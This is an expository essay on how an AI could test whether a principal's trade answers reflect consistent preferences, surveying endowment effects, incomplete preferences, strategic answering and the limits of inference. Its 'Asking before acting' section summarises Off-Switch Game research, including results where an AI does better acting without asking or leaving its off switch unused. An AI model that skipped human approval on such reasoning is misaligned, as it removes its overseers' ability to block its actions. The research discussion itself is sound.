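She may value things more when she owns them. Suppose gaining either item is worth $3 to her, but losing it is as bad as losing $6. She will then refuse to trade in either direction unless the bonus is at least $3.

She may be unable to decide. Suppose she values the mug at $5 and the chocolate at $2 when she thinks about what will last, but the reverse when she thinks about what she would enjoy today. If she trades only when she gains on both views, she too needs a bonus of about $3 to swap.

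Or she may have no preference until someone asks, and then make one up from whatever comes to mind. She may think of how useful mugs are when asked about the mug, and remember that she is hungry when asked about the chocolate.

The AI can distinguish these explanations by letting her choose between the items when she owns neither, and by changing the wording.

| | Values what she owns | Cannot decide | Makes it up when asked |
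|---|---|---|---|
| Owns neither, and the AI adds a growing bonus to the mug | Switches to the mug at one definite bonus | No settled choice over a wide range of bonuses | Switches at a bonus that depends on the question |
| Same trade in different words | Same answer | Same answer | May change her answer |

Knetsch's experiments cannot separate these explanations, because nobody who owned neither item got a bonus for choosing one of them.

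### If value depends on ownership

The two refusals no longer conflict if the test gives her a separate utility function for each status quo and compares only answers given from the same status quo. But the test then detects much less, because answers from one status quo can contradict each other only when one bundle offered contains more than another, as when she accepts the chocolate for her mug but refuses the chocolate plus five cents. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, makes this objection to treating a person with different possessions as several different people. He adds that it becomes impossible to say whether her decisions make her better or worse off, since she judges each outcome differently before and after the trade.

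The AI can strengthen the test by keeping her possessions fixed and asking about pairs of other things. While she owns the mug, it can ask, "If you had to give it up, would you rather have the chocolate or a pen?" These answers all share the same status quo, and they can form a cycle.

Another option is to assume a rule for how ownership changes value. If losses always count double, for example, her answers from one status quo restrict the answers she can consistently give from another. The test then depends on the rule being right. According to a well-known theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, people measure gains and losses from what they expect to have. If so, someone who knows she may have to exchange her mug anyway should become more willing to trade it. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014) tested this by varying the probability of a forced exchange, and the results contradicted the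 theory.

### If she cannot decide

Mandler instead proposes that her preferences never change but are incomplete, so she does not rank some pairs of options. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler argues that this is not irrational, because when two goods provide different kinds of benefit, a person can hold several conflicting views about how to trade one off against the other.

Being undecided differs from being indifferent. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, tells them apart by slightly improving one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever one gains an extra dollar. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

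To allow for indecision, suppose the principal accepts a trade exactly when she strictly prefers the offer, and otherwise keeps what she has. An acceptance still gives an arrow from the status quo to the offer. A rejection gives no arrow, because it may mean only that she is undecided. If we assume that she prefers more to less, we also draw an arrow from each bundle to any that contains more. Her answers fit a transitive but possibly incomplete preference exactly when

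- the arrows contain no cycle, and
- no path of arrows leads from a status quo to an offer that she rejected there.

Both conditions are necessary, because transitivity makes the end of any path strictly better than its start. They are also sufficient, because if they hold, we can define "better" as "reachable by a path", and by that definition she accepted only better bundles and never rejected a better one.

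The two refusals pass this test, since neither produces an arrow. The money pump that took the principal from (4, 4) to (3.9, 3.9) still fails, because she accepted every trade in it. Rejections can matter too, because if she trades A for B and B for C, she must not refuse to trade A for C.

The AI now learns less from each answer, so it should ask about each pair in both directions. The table shows how often someone answering by coin flip would pass the test if no bundle contains more than another.

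| Bundles | Questions | Coin-flipper passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 30% |
| 4 | 12 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.4% |

The test is good at detecting people who answer at random, but a person who refuses every offer always passes. The AI should include a few offers that would give her more than she already has. If she refuses those too, indecision cannot explain her refusals.

Even a decided person may refuse a trade because she has not seen enough evidence to change. Gilboa and Wang (2019), in *Rational status quo*, describe someone who holds several theories about what is best, including the theory that her current choice is best. She keeps that choice as long as this theory does better than the others on the cases she has seen. If she later accepts a trade she used to refuse, she may have learned something without her tastes changing. The AI should therefore record what she knew when she gave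 each answer.

### Giving up transitivity instead

*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the standard differently. It forbids only direct contradictions between two purchases and allows longer cycles, so the shopper who preferred an apple to a loaf, a loaf to milk and milk to an apple would pass. It cites evidence that, if tastes vary at random, British household spending fits this weaker condition but not GARP.

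They also prove a counterpart of Afriat's theorem. In place of a utility function it uses a preference function, which gives a number r(x, y) to each pair of bundles. She finds x at least as good as y when r(x, y) is zero or more. Ordinary utility is the special case r(x, y) = U(x) − U(y). Purchases pass the weaker test exactly when some continuous preference function fits them and has two properties:

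- r(x, y) rises when x gets more of any good;
- if r(x, y) is positive, r(y, x) is negative, and if r(x, y) is zero, r(y, x) is not positive.

To build one, Aguiar and colleagues take the purchases two at a time. Afriat's theorem gives a utility function for each pair, and they combine these functions as if each belonged to a different "self" within one person. Suppose a person has three selves and decides by majority vote. If the selves rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. She never contradicts herself about a single pair, because two opposing majorities would have to share a self, and no self ranks a pair both ways.

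This does not excuse the mug owner, however. When she keeps the mug, r(mug, chocolate + 5¢) is at least zero. Adding five cents to the mug makes it positive, so

r(mug + 5¢, chocolate + 5¢) > 0.

When she keeps the chocolate, the same reasoning gives

r(chocolate + 5¢, mug + 5¢) > 0.

The second property rules out both of these being true. So the mug owner fails even without transitivity, while the money pump from (4, 4) to (3.9, 3.9) passes, because no two of its three trades contradict each other. The test that allows for indecision passes the mug owner and fails the money pump. Neither test is simply more lenient than the other, so a tester has to decide which kind of inconsistency to tolerate.

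Dropping transitivity also makes it harder to act for her. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she will prefer one of the others to whichever option the AI picks for her. Aguiar and colleagues note that a preference function may have no best bundle for some budgets.

### Ought she to be consistent?

The usual argument that the principal ought to be consistent is that a money pump can exploit anyone with cyclic preferences. The philosophers Ruth Chang and Johan Gustafsson have discussed a similar argument against incomplete preferences. Suppose the principal has a mug and five cents, and cannot rank some chocolate against the mug, with or without the five cents. She might swap the mug and five cents for the chocolate, and then the chocolate for the mug alone, because each time she doesn't prefer what she has. She would then have lost five cents, even if she knew from the start which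 trades were coming.

Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. Thornley replies that the trader's preferences don't require her to make both trades. She can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she has traded the mug and five cents for the chocolate, she then refuses to trade the chocolate for the mug alone. She doesn't prefer the mug to the chocolate, so refusing leaves her no worse off by her own standards.

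Thornley argues mainly against the claim that theorems prove advanced AI systems must maximize expected utility or else lose things they value. He points out that the best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows only that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy certain axioms, including completeness. The theorem does not cover losses. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

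She must also be able to follow the policy without acting against her preferences. Thornley proves that she can if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can reason backwards from the last one. With trade offers she doesn't need to know what is coming, because she can always keep what she has. Suppose she gave up X for Y, unable to rank them, and the AI now offers Z, which she prefers to Y. The policy would rule out this trade only if she preferred X to Z. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer X to Y, which contradicts the assumption that she couldn't rank them.

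The mug owner is even safer, because she never trades when she is undecided. If her strict preferences are transitive, each trade gives her something she prefers to everything she held before, so no series of trades can leave her worse off.

But her caution can make her miss a sure gain. If she had swapped the mug for the chocolate plus five cents, and then the chocolate for the mug plus another five, she would have had the mug and ten cents. She refused both trades and gained nothing. The AI can avoid this by combining the trades into a single offer of ten cents for nothing, which she has no reason to refuse.

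Thornley's policy complicates testing, because the answers of a trader who follows it depend on what she has turned down. She might ordinarily trade the chocolate for the mug, but refuse if she had earlier given up the mug and five cents. A tester who recorded only the two bundles would see her give different answers to the same offer.

Some philosophers also defend valuing a thing more because one already has it. Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, argues that this is sometimes fully rational. He sees no plausible way to call it irrational if the rationality of a preference depends only on the person's own attitudes. On one theory of what is objectively worth wanting, it is also reasonable to favour valuable things that already exist over equally good replacements. On that view, the mug owner's preference is not a mistake that an AI should correct.

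### Preferences made up when someone asks

None of this helps if she had no preference before the AI asked. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 years of evidence that people often have no preference until they are asked. People may choose one option but rate the other higher. They respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same survey question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated on some political issues.

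A person can make up a preference on the spot and still pass a cycle test. Suppose the AI asks the principal about every pair among six gifts. At the first question she decides that gifts should last, and she answers all 15 questions on that basis, so her answers contain no cycle. If the AI asked again a week later, starting with a question about chocolate, she might decide that gifts should be enjoyed at once. Her answers would again contain no cycle, but they would rank the gifts differently.

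The AI therefore has to vary things that should not matter, such as the date, the wording and the order of the options. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a check for each of these, and a fourth that tests whether someone takes the same position on different questions about the same value. They applied some of these checks to two datasets of the kind developers use to train chat models, in which people rated items on a scale of up to 100. A cycle test could not find inconsistencies in such data, because single scores always put the items in a consistent order.

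In the first dataset, PRISM, people rated chatbot responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot that answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person probably had no real opinion, and that in 14 the person had made one up on the spot. They picked these cases because the scores differed, so the figures do not show how common either problem is.

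In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. The requests included three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The average rating for the reactor pair also fell from 80 to 65 with the second wording, so asking more people would not have removed the difference.

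In the study's best-known result, filtering out the more inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

This result is weaker evidence than the repeated ratings because it is based on a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each person's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied within random groups of requests that person had rated. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones on the same theme will look less consistent than someone who rates them all near 100. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher.

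The verdicts also came from simulated panels of five people. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and panels from the inconsistent half on 11. Some requests may have been so close to the dividing line that any change in the panel could change the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering people in this way would produce a better reward model.

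Repeating questions is an easier and more direct check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of the items, with at least 20 others between an item and its repeat so that people don't just answer from memory. To measure one person's reliability, they suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats. That is a lot for a principal who answers only a few dozen offers, so an AI may have to spread the repeats over several weeks and use them only for the goods it trades most often.

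Repeating a question will not reveal that a rater understands it differently from the person who wrote it. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each can apply her own meaning consistently for months and pass all of these checks. To detect such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing people about how they read the question or comparing how different groups answer it.

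## Principals who answer strategically or read something into the offer

A principal can have settled preferences, make no mistakes and still give answers that do not show which bundle she likes better. She compares everything she expects to follow from accepting with everything she expects from rejecting. She may turn down a trade she would like if she expects that rejecting it will bring better offers later. If the offer makes her suspicious, she may also turn down a bundle she would gladly take from someone else.

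### Rejecting a good offer to get a better one

Suppose a good is worth 10 to her in each of two rounds, and the AI first offers it at a price of 8. The second-round price stays at 8 if she accepts and falls to 4 if she rejects. Let w be the weight she gives to the second round compared with the first.

| First answer | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2w |
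| Reject | 0 | 6 | 6w |

She rejects if 6w is more than 2 + 2w, that is, if w is more than 1/2. A naive learner concludes that the good is worth less than 8 to her. When she buys at 4, it narrows the value to between 4 and 8, and it can't detect the error from her answers.

Even if the AI is on her side, she has the same reason to hold out when it haggles with sellers for her and they can see her answers.

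She lost 2 by rejecting the first offer, the gap between her value and the price. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) notes that the loss from a lie in the current round is always this gap. The loss is therefore smallest when the price is close to her value, which is also when the AI would learn most from an honest answer.

Asking more questions averages out random mistakes but not lies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes buyers who misstate their own characteristics to get a lower price. More data does not shrink the seller's error, because the buyers are responding to the pricing rule.

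### What a seller can learn from repeated sales

Most of the theory comes from online advertising. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a website that sells advertising space to the same advertiser thousands of times. Often nobody else is bidding, so the seller names a price and the advertiser accepts or rejects it.

A standard learning algorithm guarantees that, given the answers it received, no single fixed price would have earned much more. This does little to protect the seller from a buyer who answers strategically. A buyer who values each advertisement at $1 can reject every price above one cent. The algorithm then learns to charge a cent or less, and the guarantee still holds because no higher price would have sold. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have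 earned from an honest buyer, and call the shortfall strategic regret.

The minimum strategic regret depends on the buyer's patience. Suppose each round counts γ times as much to her as the round before. The sum of these weights, T_γ, measures how far ahead she looks. It is never more than 10 if γ is 0.9, but it equals the total number of rounds if she does not discount. Amin and colleagues prove that when the buyer's values lie between 0 and 1, every pricing algorithm has a strategic regret of at least T_γ/12 against some buyer. This lower bound stays below 1 for γ = 0.9 however long the sales continue, but it grows by 1/12 with each round if the buyer does not discount.

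*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) says a buyer lies when she rejects a price below her value. If the seller searches for her value by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices, a single lie can keep the price below half her value. The paper proposes repeating a rejected price for several rounds before lowering it, which can make lying expensive for an impatient buyer.

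In the example, suppose the sales go on indefinitely and the price falls from 8 to 4 only after n rejections in a row. She gains 2 in every round if she accepts from the start, or 6 in every round after the first n if she holds out. She holds out if γⁿ is more than 1/3. If γ is 0.9, requiring 11 rejections is enough to make her accept at once. If γ is 0.99, it takes 110, and if she does not discount, she holds out however large n is.

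Giving her more than two options also helps. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) starts with a buyer who ignores the future. The seller lets her choose any probability a of receiving the good, at a price of a²/2. If the good is worth v to her, her expected gain is va − a²/2, which is highest when a = v. If it is worth 60 cents, she buys a 60% chance for 18 cents, which reveals her value exactly. A yes-or-no answer would show only whether her value is above or below one price. For buyers who look ahead but discount at a constant rate, Zuo shows that a menu of two options per round keeps the total regret bounded however many rounds there are. With single prices, the regret has to keep growing, though extremely slowly.

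### When the buyer is as patient as the seller

Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, prove that if the buyer and seller discount the future equally, the seller cannot do better than charge one constant price and ignore the buyer's answers. A "big deal", in which the buyer pays for all the goods in the first round or gets none, is equally good for the seller.

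Suppose a good is worth either 4 or 10 to the buyer, with equal odds, and there are two rounds without discounting. A seller who always charges 10 earns an average of 10 over the two rounds, because half of all buyers pay it twice. A seller who wants to learn the buyer's value might start at 10, keep that price after an acceptance and cut it to 4 after a rejection. But a buyer who values the good at 10 gains nothing by accepting, and gains 6 by rejecting and buying at 4 in the second round. Both kinds of buyer therefore reject first and pay 4 later, so the seller earns only 4 in total.

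Vanunts and Drutsa find that changing prices can raise revenue whenever either side is more patient than the other.

These results assume that the seller announces a pricing rule and keeps to it. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies a seller who cannot commit to one. Earlier work found an equilibrium with patient strategic buyers in which the seller learns nothing and can end up giving the good away every day. The paper shows that this equilibrium disappears if some buyers are naive and accept any price below their value. In other equilibria, the seller learns a useful amount over a long series of sales. With only two rounds, however, adding a few naive buyers can lower revenue, because a strategic buyer who rejects can now pass for a naive one with a low value.

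Selling is also an unusual case. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, call the result for equally patient buyers the No Learning Theorem. They ask whether it extends to other games in which a leader sets a policy and a follower with private information responds. They prove that when payoffs are drawn at random and there are many possible types of follower, the leader can almost always profit from learning. In a sale, a lower price helps the buyer by exactly as much as it hurts the seller. The interests of an AI that serves the principal need not conflict with hers in this way. If it uses her answers only to find trades she will like, she has little reason to mislead it.

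### Consistent lies and inconsistent honesty

A consistency test does not detect strategic answers. Suppose each unit of the good is worth $10 to the principal, but she answers every offer as if it were worth $5. The utility function "dollars plus 5 for each unit of the good" rationalizes all her answers. This function is monotone and concave with a fixed exchange rate, so she passes every test however many questions the AI asks. A more powerful test does not help, because her answers do follow a ranking, though not her own. Someone who sticks to a simple false story may even look more consistent than someone who honestly weighs each offer.

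Principals have even more room to mislead when there are many goods. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization from Revealed Preferences* (Amin, Cummings and colleagues, 2015) reports a result by Cummings, Echenique and Wierman about shoppers who choose bundles to hinder a merchant's learning. The merchant can learn nothing without assuming that the shopper's utility is separable, meaning that each good contributes to it independently of the others.

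Honest answers, on the other hand, can fail. Suppose the principal has $20 and no kettle. On Monday she turns down a kettle for $8, because she expects a sale on Tuesday at $4. On Tuesday there is no sale, and she buys the kettle for $9. If we record only the bundles, a monotone utility function would have to satisfy

U($12, kettle) > U($11, kettle) ≥ U($20, no kettle) ≥ U($12, kettle),

which is impossible. Yet she wanted the kettle throughout and misled nobody. What she turned down on Monday was a kettle for $8, and what she kept was $20 together with the prospect of a kettle for $4.

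If the tester describes each option by the consequences the principal expected, and may assume any expectations, then any answer can be explained. The principal could have rejected an offer because she expected something better, or accepted it because she feared something worse. The tester therefore has to restrict the principal's possible beliefs as well as her possible preferences. Castillo and colleagues had to do this for the proposers in their ultimatum experiment, whose best offer depends on what they think the responder will accept. They assumed that proposers expect responders to have quasi-monotone preferences, and about 80% of the beliefs that participants reported fitted this assumption.

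People may also change their answers because they know an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five studies in which people accepted or rejected proposed splits of money. In one study of 213 people, those who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair splits more often than the others, according to TRIADS, a programme at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the research. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people adjust their behaviour to teach an AI the habits they want it to have. Kool is more cautious about motives in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers did not ask participants for their reasons, and the setting may have brought out a dislike of unfairness. The behaviour also continued when it no longer served to train the AI, which strategic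 calculation alone would not explain.

### The offer as evidence

So far we have assumed that the principal knows what the bundles are worth to her. If the proposer knows more about them than she does, the offer itself is evidence about their worth.

Suppose the principal owns an asset worth 40 to her, and the AI offers to swap it for another that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. She judges gambles by their average value. If the AI knows no more than she does, the offered asset is worth 50 to her and she should accept.

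Now suppose the proposer knows what the asset is worth, and always offers it when it is worthless but only a quarter of the time when it is valuable. If four of eight assets are worthless and four are valuable, the proposer offers all four worthless ones and, on average, one valuable one. Only one offer in five is for a valuable asset, so the expected value falls to 20 and she should refuse.

| When the proposer makes the offer | Expected value | Her best answer |
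|---|---|---|
| Without knowing the value | 50 | accept |
| Always if worthless, a quarter of the time if valuable | 20 | reject |
| Only if valuable | 100 | accept |

Her preferences are the same in all three rows. She would accept if the proposer offered at least two thirds of the valuable assets, since the expected value of an offered asset would then be at least 40. An AI that ignored this reasoning would take her refusal to mean that she prefers a sure 40 to an even chance of 0 or 100, and might treat her as cautious about risk.

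The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that this reasoning can destroy a market. Suppose used cars are worth between 0 and 100 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer. At a price of 60, only owners who value their cars at less than 60 will sell. Those cars are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to a buyer, so a buyer should not pay 60. The same calculation rules out every other price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

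Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's 1982 no-trade theorem covers trades with no such difference in value. Suppose two people start with the same beliefs and have no reason to trade except that one or both have since learned something. One person's gain is then the other's loss. If each reasons correctly about why the other has agreed, neither can expect to gain from the trade. A principal who refuses every speculative trade may therefore be reasoning correctly.

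Exchanging apples for bread is different, because tastes differ, both sides can gain, and the principal can look at the apples. The problem is most serious for things like shares, used goods and insurance, where quality is hidden and matters to everyone in much the same way.

Reading something into the offer can even make a careful principal look as if she dislikes money. Suppose the proposer offers valuable assets half the time, never with a bonus. The other half of the time it offers worthless assets, and it adds a $10 bonus to half of those offers. She accepts the plain offer, which is worth $50 to her. She refuses the offer with the bonus, which is worth only $10 because the bonus shows that the asset is worthless. In the recorded answers, she has accepted a bundle and rejected the same bundle plus $10, which no monotone utility function allows. Small bonuses therefore help an AI identify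 strict preferences only if the principal doesn't read anything into them.

### Asking before acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a well-known model in AI safety that has almost the same form as a trade offer. In the model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or block it by pressing an off switch.

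Suppose now that, in the same exchange of assets, the principal knows what the other asset is worth and the AI does not. The trade is equally likely to gain her 60 or lose her 40. If the AI trades without asking, she gains 10 on average, and if it does nothing, she gains 0. If it asks, she allows the good trade and blocks the bad one, for an average gain of 30. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

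The result weakens if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, asking yields 0.5 × 0.6 × 60 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 10, no better than trading without her consent. With a higher error rate, the AI does better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that, when the human has limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about the human's utilities, though uncertainty alone does not guarantee this.

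So if an AI explained contradictions by counting the kettle purchase and every refusal based on suspicion as errors, it would overestimate how often she is wrong. It might then conclude that it should stop asking her, although she had reasoned correctly each time. The theorem also assumes that her answer depends only on the proposed action. If she blocks good actions in the hope of better proposals, a block no longer shows that the action was bad.

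Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give both sides private information. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code suits 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth to both of them, and not running it is worth 0.

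| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the code from the request. She should then refuse on version 1.0, where running it would be worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it would be worth 2, for an overall average of 1. The best plan is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. Her answers stay the same, but the AI now gains the 3 from running legacy code on version 1.0, which her refusal had prevented, and the average rises to 7/4. The AI therefore does best by sometimes acting without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

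The simplest fix is for the AI to tell her which code it has. She can then make the right decision in all four cases, for an average of 2, and the AI can always ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can tell her everything it has observed, it can leave the decision to her. But in some of their examples, partial measures, such as giving the human more information or letting the AI send a limited message, make it optimal for the AI to ask less often.

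### Feedback from many people

When an AI learns from a group, the members want different things from it, so each has a reason to exaggerate even if the AI means well. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as becoming strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers.

Suppose three people want an assistant's formality set at 2, 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average, 4. The person who wants 6 can raise it to 5.3 by asking for 10. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 4 whether she asks for 6 or 10, and asking for less than 4 would move it further from 6. The median is strategyproof here, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting what they want.

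Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods for learning from diverse groups are not strategyproof, and that one strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, she does this by claiming a strong preference about a feature that neither she nor anyone else cares about. They also prove that with k people, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average welfare. With a single principal, k is 1, so there is no such loss.

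The paper's method estimates reward parameters for each person and takes the median across people. It is only approximately strategyproof, and it assumes the AI can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Under these conditions, it approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and answers grow.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes every strategyproof method as, in effect, giving each person a menu that depends only on other people's reports, then picking her favourite from it. One such method takes a separate vote on each decision and ignores how strongly people feel. Another picks a person at random and follows her preferences. With only one principal, there are no other reports to determine the menu, so the AI has to fix it before she answers.

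### Remedies

If later questions depend on earlier answers, she can still gain by answering dishonestly, even when the AI carries out only one answer, chosen at random. In the two-round example, suppose the AI carries out either answer with equal probability. If she accepts at 8, the second offer is also at 8, and she gains 2 on average. If she rejects, the second offer is at 4, and she gains 3 on average, so she still rejects. If the AI instead commits to offering both prices, 8 and 4, whatever she says, she gains 4 on average by accepting both and 3 by rejecting the first and accepting the second.

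Random payment can also distort answers about risk. Take the principal who kept a sure $50 when she could have had a 60% chance of $100, but gave up a 25% chance of $50 for a 14% chance of $100. Suppose the AI asks her about the sure $50 as one of four questions and will carry out one answer, picked at random. She is then choosing between a 25% chance of $50 and a 15% chance of $100. If she thinks of it that way, she will now give up the sure $50 for the 60% chance of $100. This distortion doesn't affect people who satisfy the independence axiom or who consider each question on its own. With 100 questions, each answer has only a 1% chance of counting, so she may not think hard about any of them.

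Another remedy is to use each answer only for the trade it concerns, so that the principal has no future offers to influence. Amin and colleagues note that the same is true of buyers when a seller meets a new one in every round and sets prices using only earlier buyers' answers. But an AI that ignores the principal's past answers cannot learn what she wants. It could use her answers to serve other people, but that keeps her honest only if she does not care what happens to those people.

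Fixing the whole list of offers in advance lets the AI learn while keeping her honest during the test. This hardly limits a consistency test, since asking about every pair among six bundles needs no adaptation. The difficulty comes when the AI uses what it has learned. In the advertising model, a seller who posts random prices gets honest answers and soon has a good estimate of the buyer's values. But Amin and colleagues point out that the seller cannot profit from this estimate if the buyer is patient, because the buyer would start to lie as soon as her answers affected later prices.

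A compromise is to wait before using the answers. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) shows that if the learner waits D rounds and gains are at most 1 per round, a person with discount factor γ never gives up more than γ^D/(1 − γ) in the current round to influence later ones. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 50 rounds lowers this limit to about 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the same limit requires a delay of about 760 rounds, which is more trades than most people would make in years.

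None of these remedies stops her from reading something into the offers. The AI can prevent this by picking the offers at random before it looks up what the assets are worth, and telling her so. The asset that might be worth 0 or 100 is then worth 50 to her again. This works only if she believes the AI, and only while the AI doesn't know what the assets are worth. If it later learns that the asset is worthless, it must either warn her, which spoils the question, or let her make a bad trade to preserve the test.

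## What consistent answers let an AI infer about values

Even if the principal answers honestly, makes no slips and passes every test, many utility functions fit her answers, as with purchases, so the AI doesn't know which one is hers. For the principal who held (4, 4), accepted (2, 7) and rejected (1, 10), two functions that fit are U = a^0.4 b^0.6 and V = min(3a + 2b − 20, 4a + b − 15), where a is the number of apples and b the number of loaves.

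| Bundle | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4.00 | 0 |
| (2, 7) | 4.24 | 0 |
| (1, 10) | 3.98 | −1 |
| (1.5, 8.5) | 4.25 | −0.5 |

Both functions are monotone and concave. Under V, she is indifferent between (4, 4) and (2, 7), which the weak reading allows. If the AI now offers (1.5, 8.5) for (4, 4), she would accept under U and refuse under V, and her two answers don't determine which she will do.

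### What her answers settle

If her utility function is monotone and concave, the AI can infer her answers to some other offers. The bundle (3, 5.5) is halfway between (4, 4) and (2, 7). A concave function ranks this midpoint at least as high as the worse of the two, so it is at least as good as (4, 4), and she should accept it unless she is indifferent.

She should refuse (0, 12). The bundle (1, 9.5) is halfway between (0, 12) and (2, 7). If (0, 12) were at least as good as (4, 4), then (1, 9.5) would be too, and (1, 10), which has more bread, would be better than (4, 4), but she rejected (1, 10).

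The same reasoning gives limits for any number of apples.

| Apples offered | She must refuse below | She must accept above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 loaves | 4 loaves |
| 3 | 4 loaves | 5.5 loaves |
| 2 | 4 loaves | 7 loaves |
| 1.5 | 4 loaves | no limit |
| 1 | 10 loaves | no limit |
| 0 | 13 loaves | no limit |

If an offer includes fewer than two apples, the AI cannot be sure she would accept it, no matter how much bread comes with it. She has never accepted fewer than two apples, and the second apple may matter more to her than any number of loaves.

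How much an AI can infer depends as much on the assumptions as on the answers. Without concavity, her answers no longer settle either (3, 5.5) or (0, 12). Without monotonicity as well, they predict nothing about any new bundle. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other explains those purchases perfectly but is useless for predicting the next one.

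Hal Varian worked out the general form of such bounds for purchases in 1982, in the paper that named GARP. His method finds which new choices would keep the whole record consistent. Suppose a shopper buys (4, 4) at prices (1, 1), and the AI is predicting what she will buy at prices (1, 2) with 12 to spend. She can just afford (4, 4) again. If she bought more than four loaves, for example (2, 5), she would be choosing a bundle she passed up on the first trip, when it cost 7 and she spent 8. That would violate GARP, so she should buy at most four loaves, but anything on the budget line from (4, 4) to (12, 0) is possible.

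Varian's method also bounds her indifference curves. Her purchase of (4, 4) at prices (1, 1) shows that every bundle costing less than 8 at those prices is worse, and monotonicity makes every bundle that contains more than (4, 4) better. Bundles such as (7, 2) fall in neither region, so she might rank them above or below (4, 4). If she later has 9 to spend at the same prices and buys (7, 2), she could have bought (4, 4) for only 8, so (7, 2) is better. If her utility function is concave, every mixture of the two, such as (5.5, 3), is also better than (4, 4).

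An AI can accept the trades that these bounds settle on her behalf, and ask her about the rest.

### How much she prefers it

Even if the AI knew how she ranks every bundle, it would not know how strongly she prefers one to another. Under U, a move from (4, 4) to (2, 7) gains her 0.24, and a move from (4, 4) to (1, 10) loses her 0.02. Stretching the utility scale below 4 by a factor of 1,000 raises that loss to about 19. The new function is still monotone and concave, and it ranks all bundles the same way, so it predicts the same answer to every trade offer.

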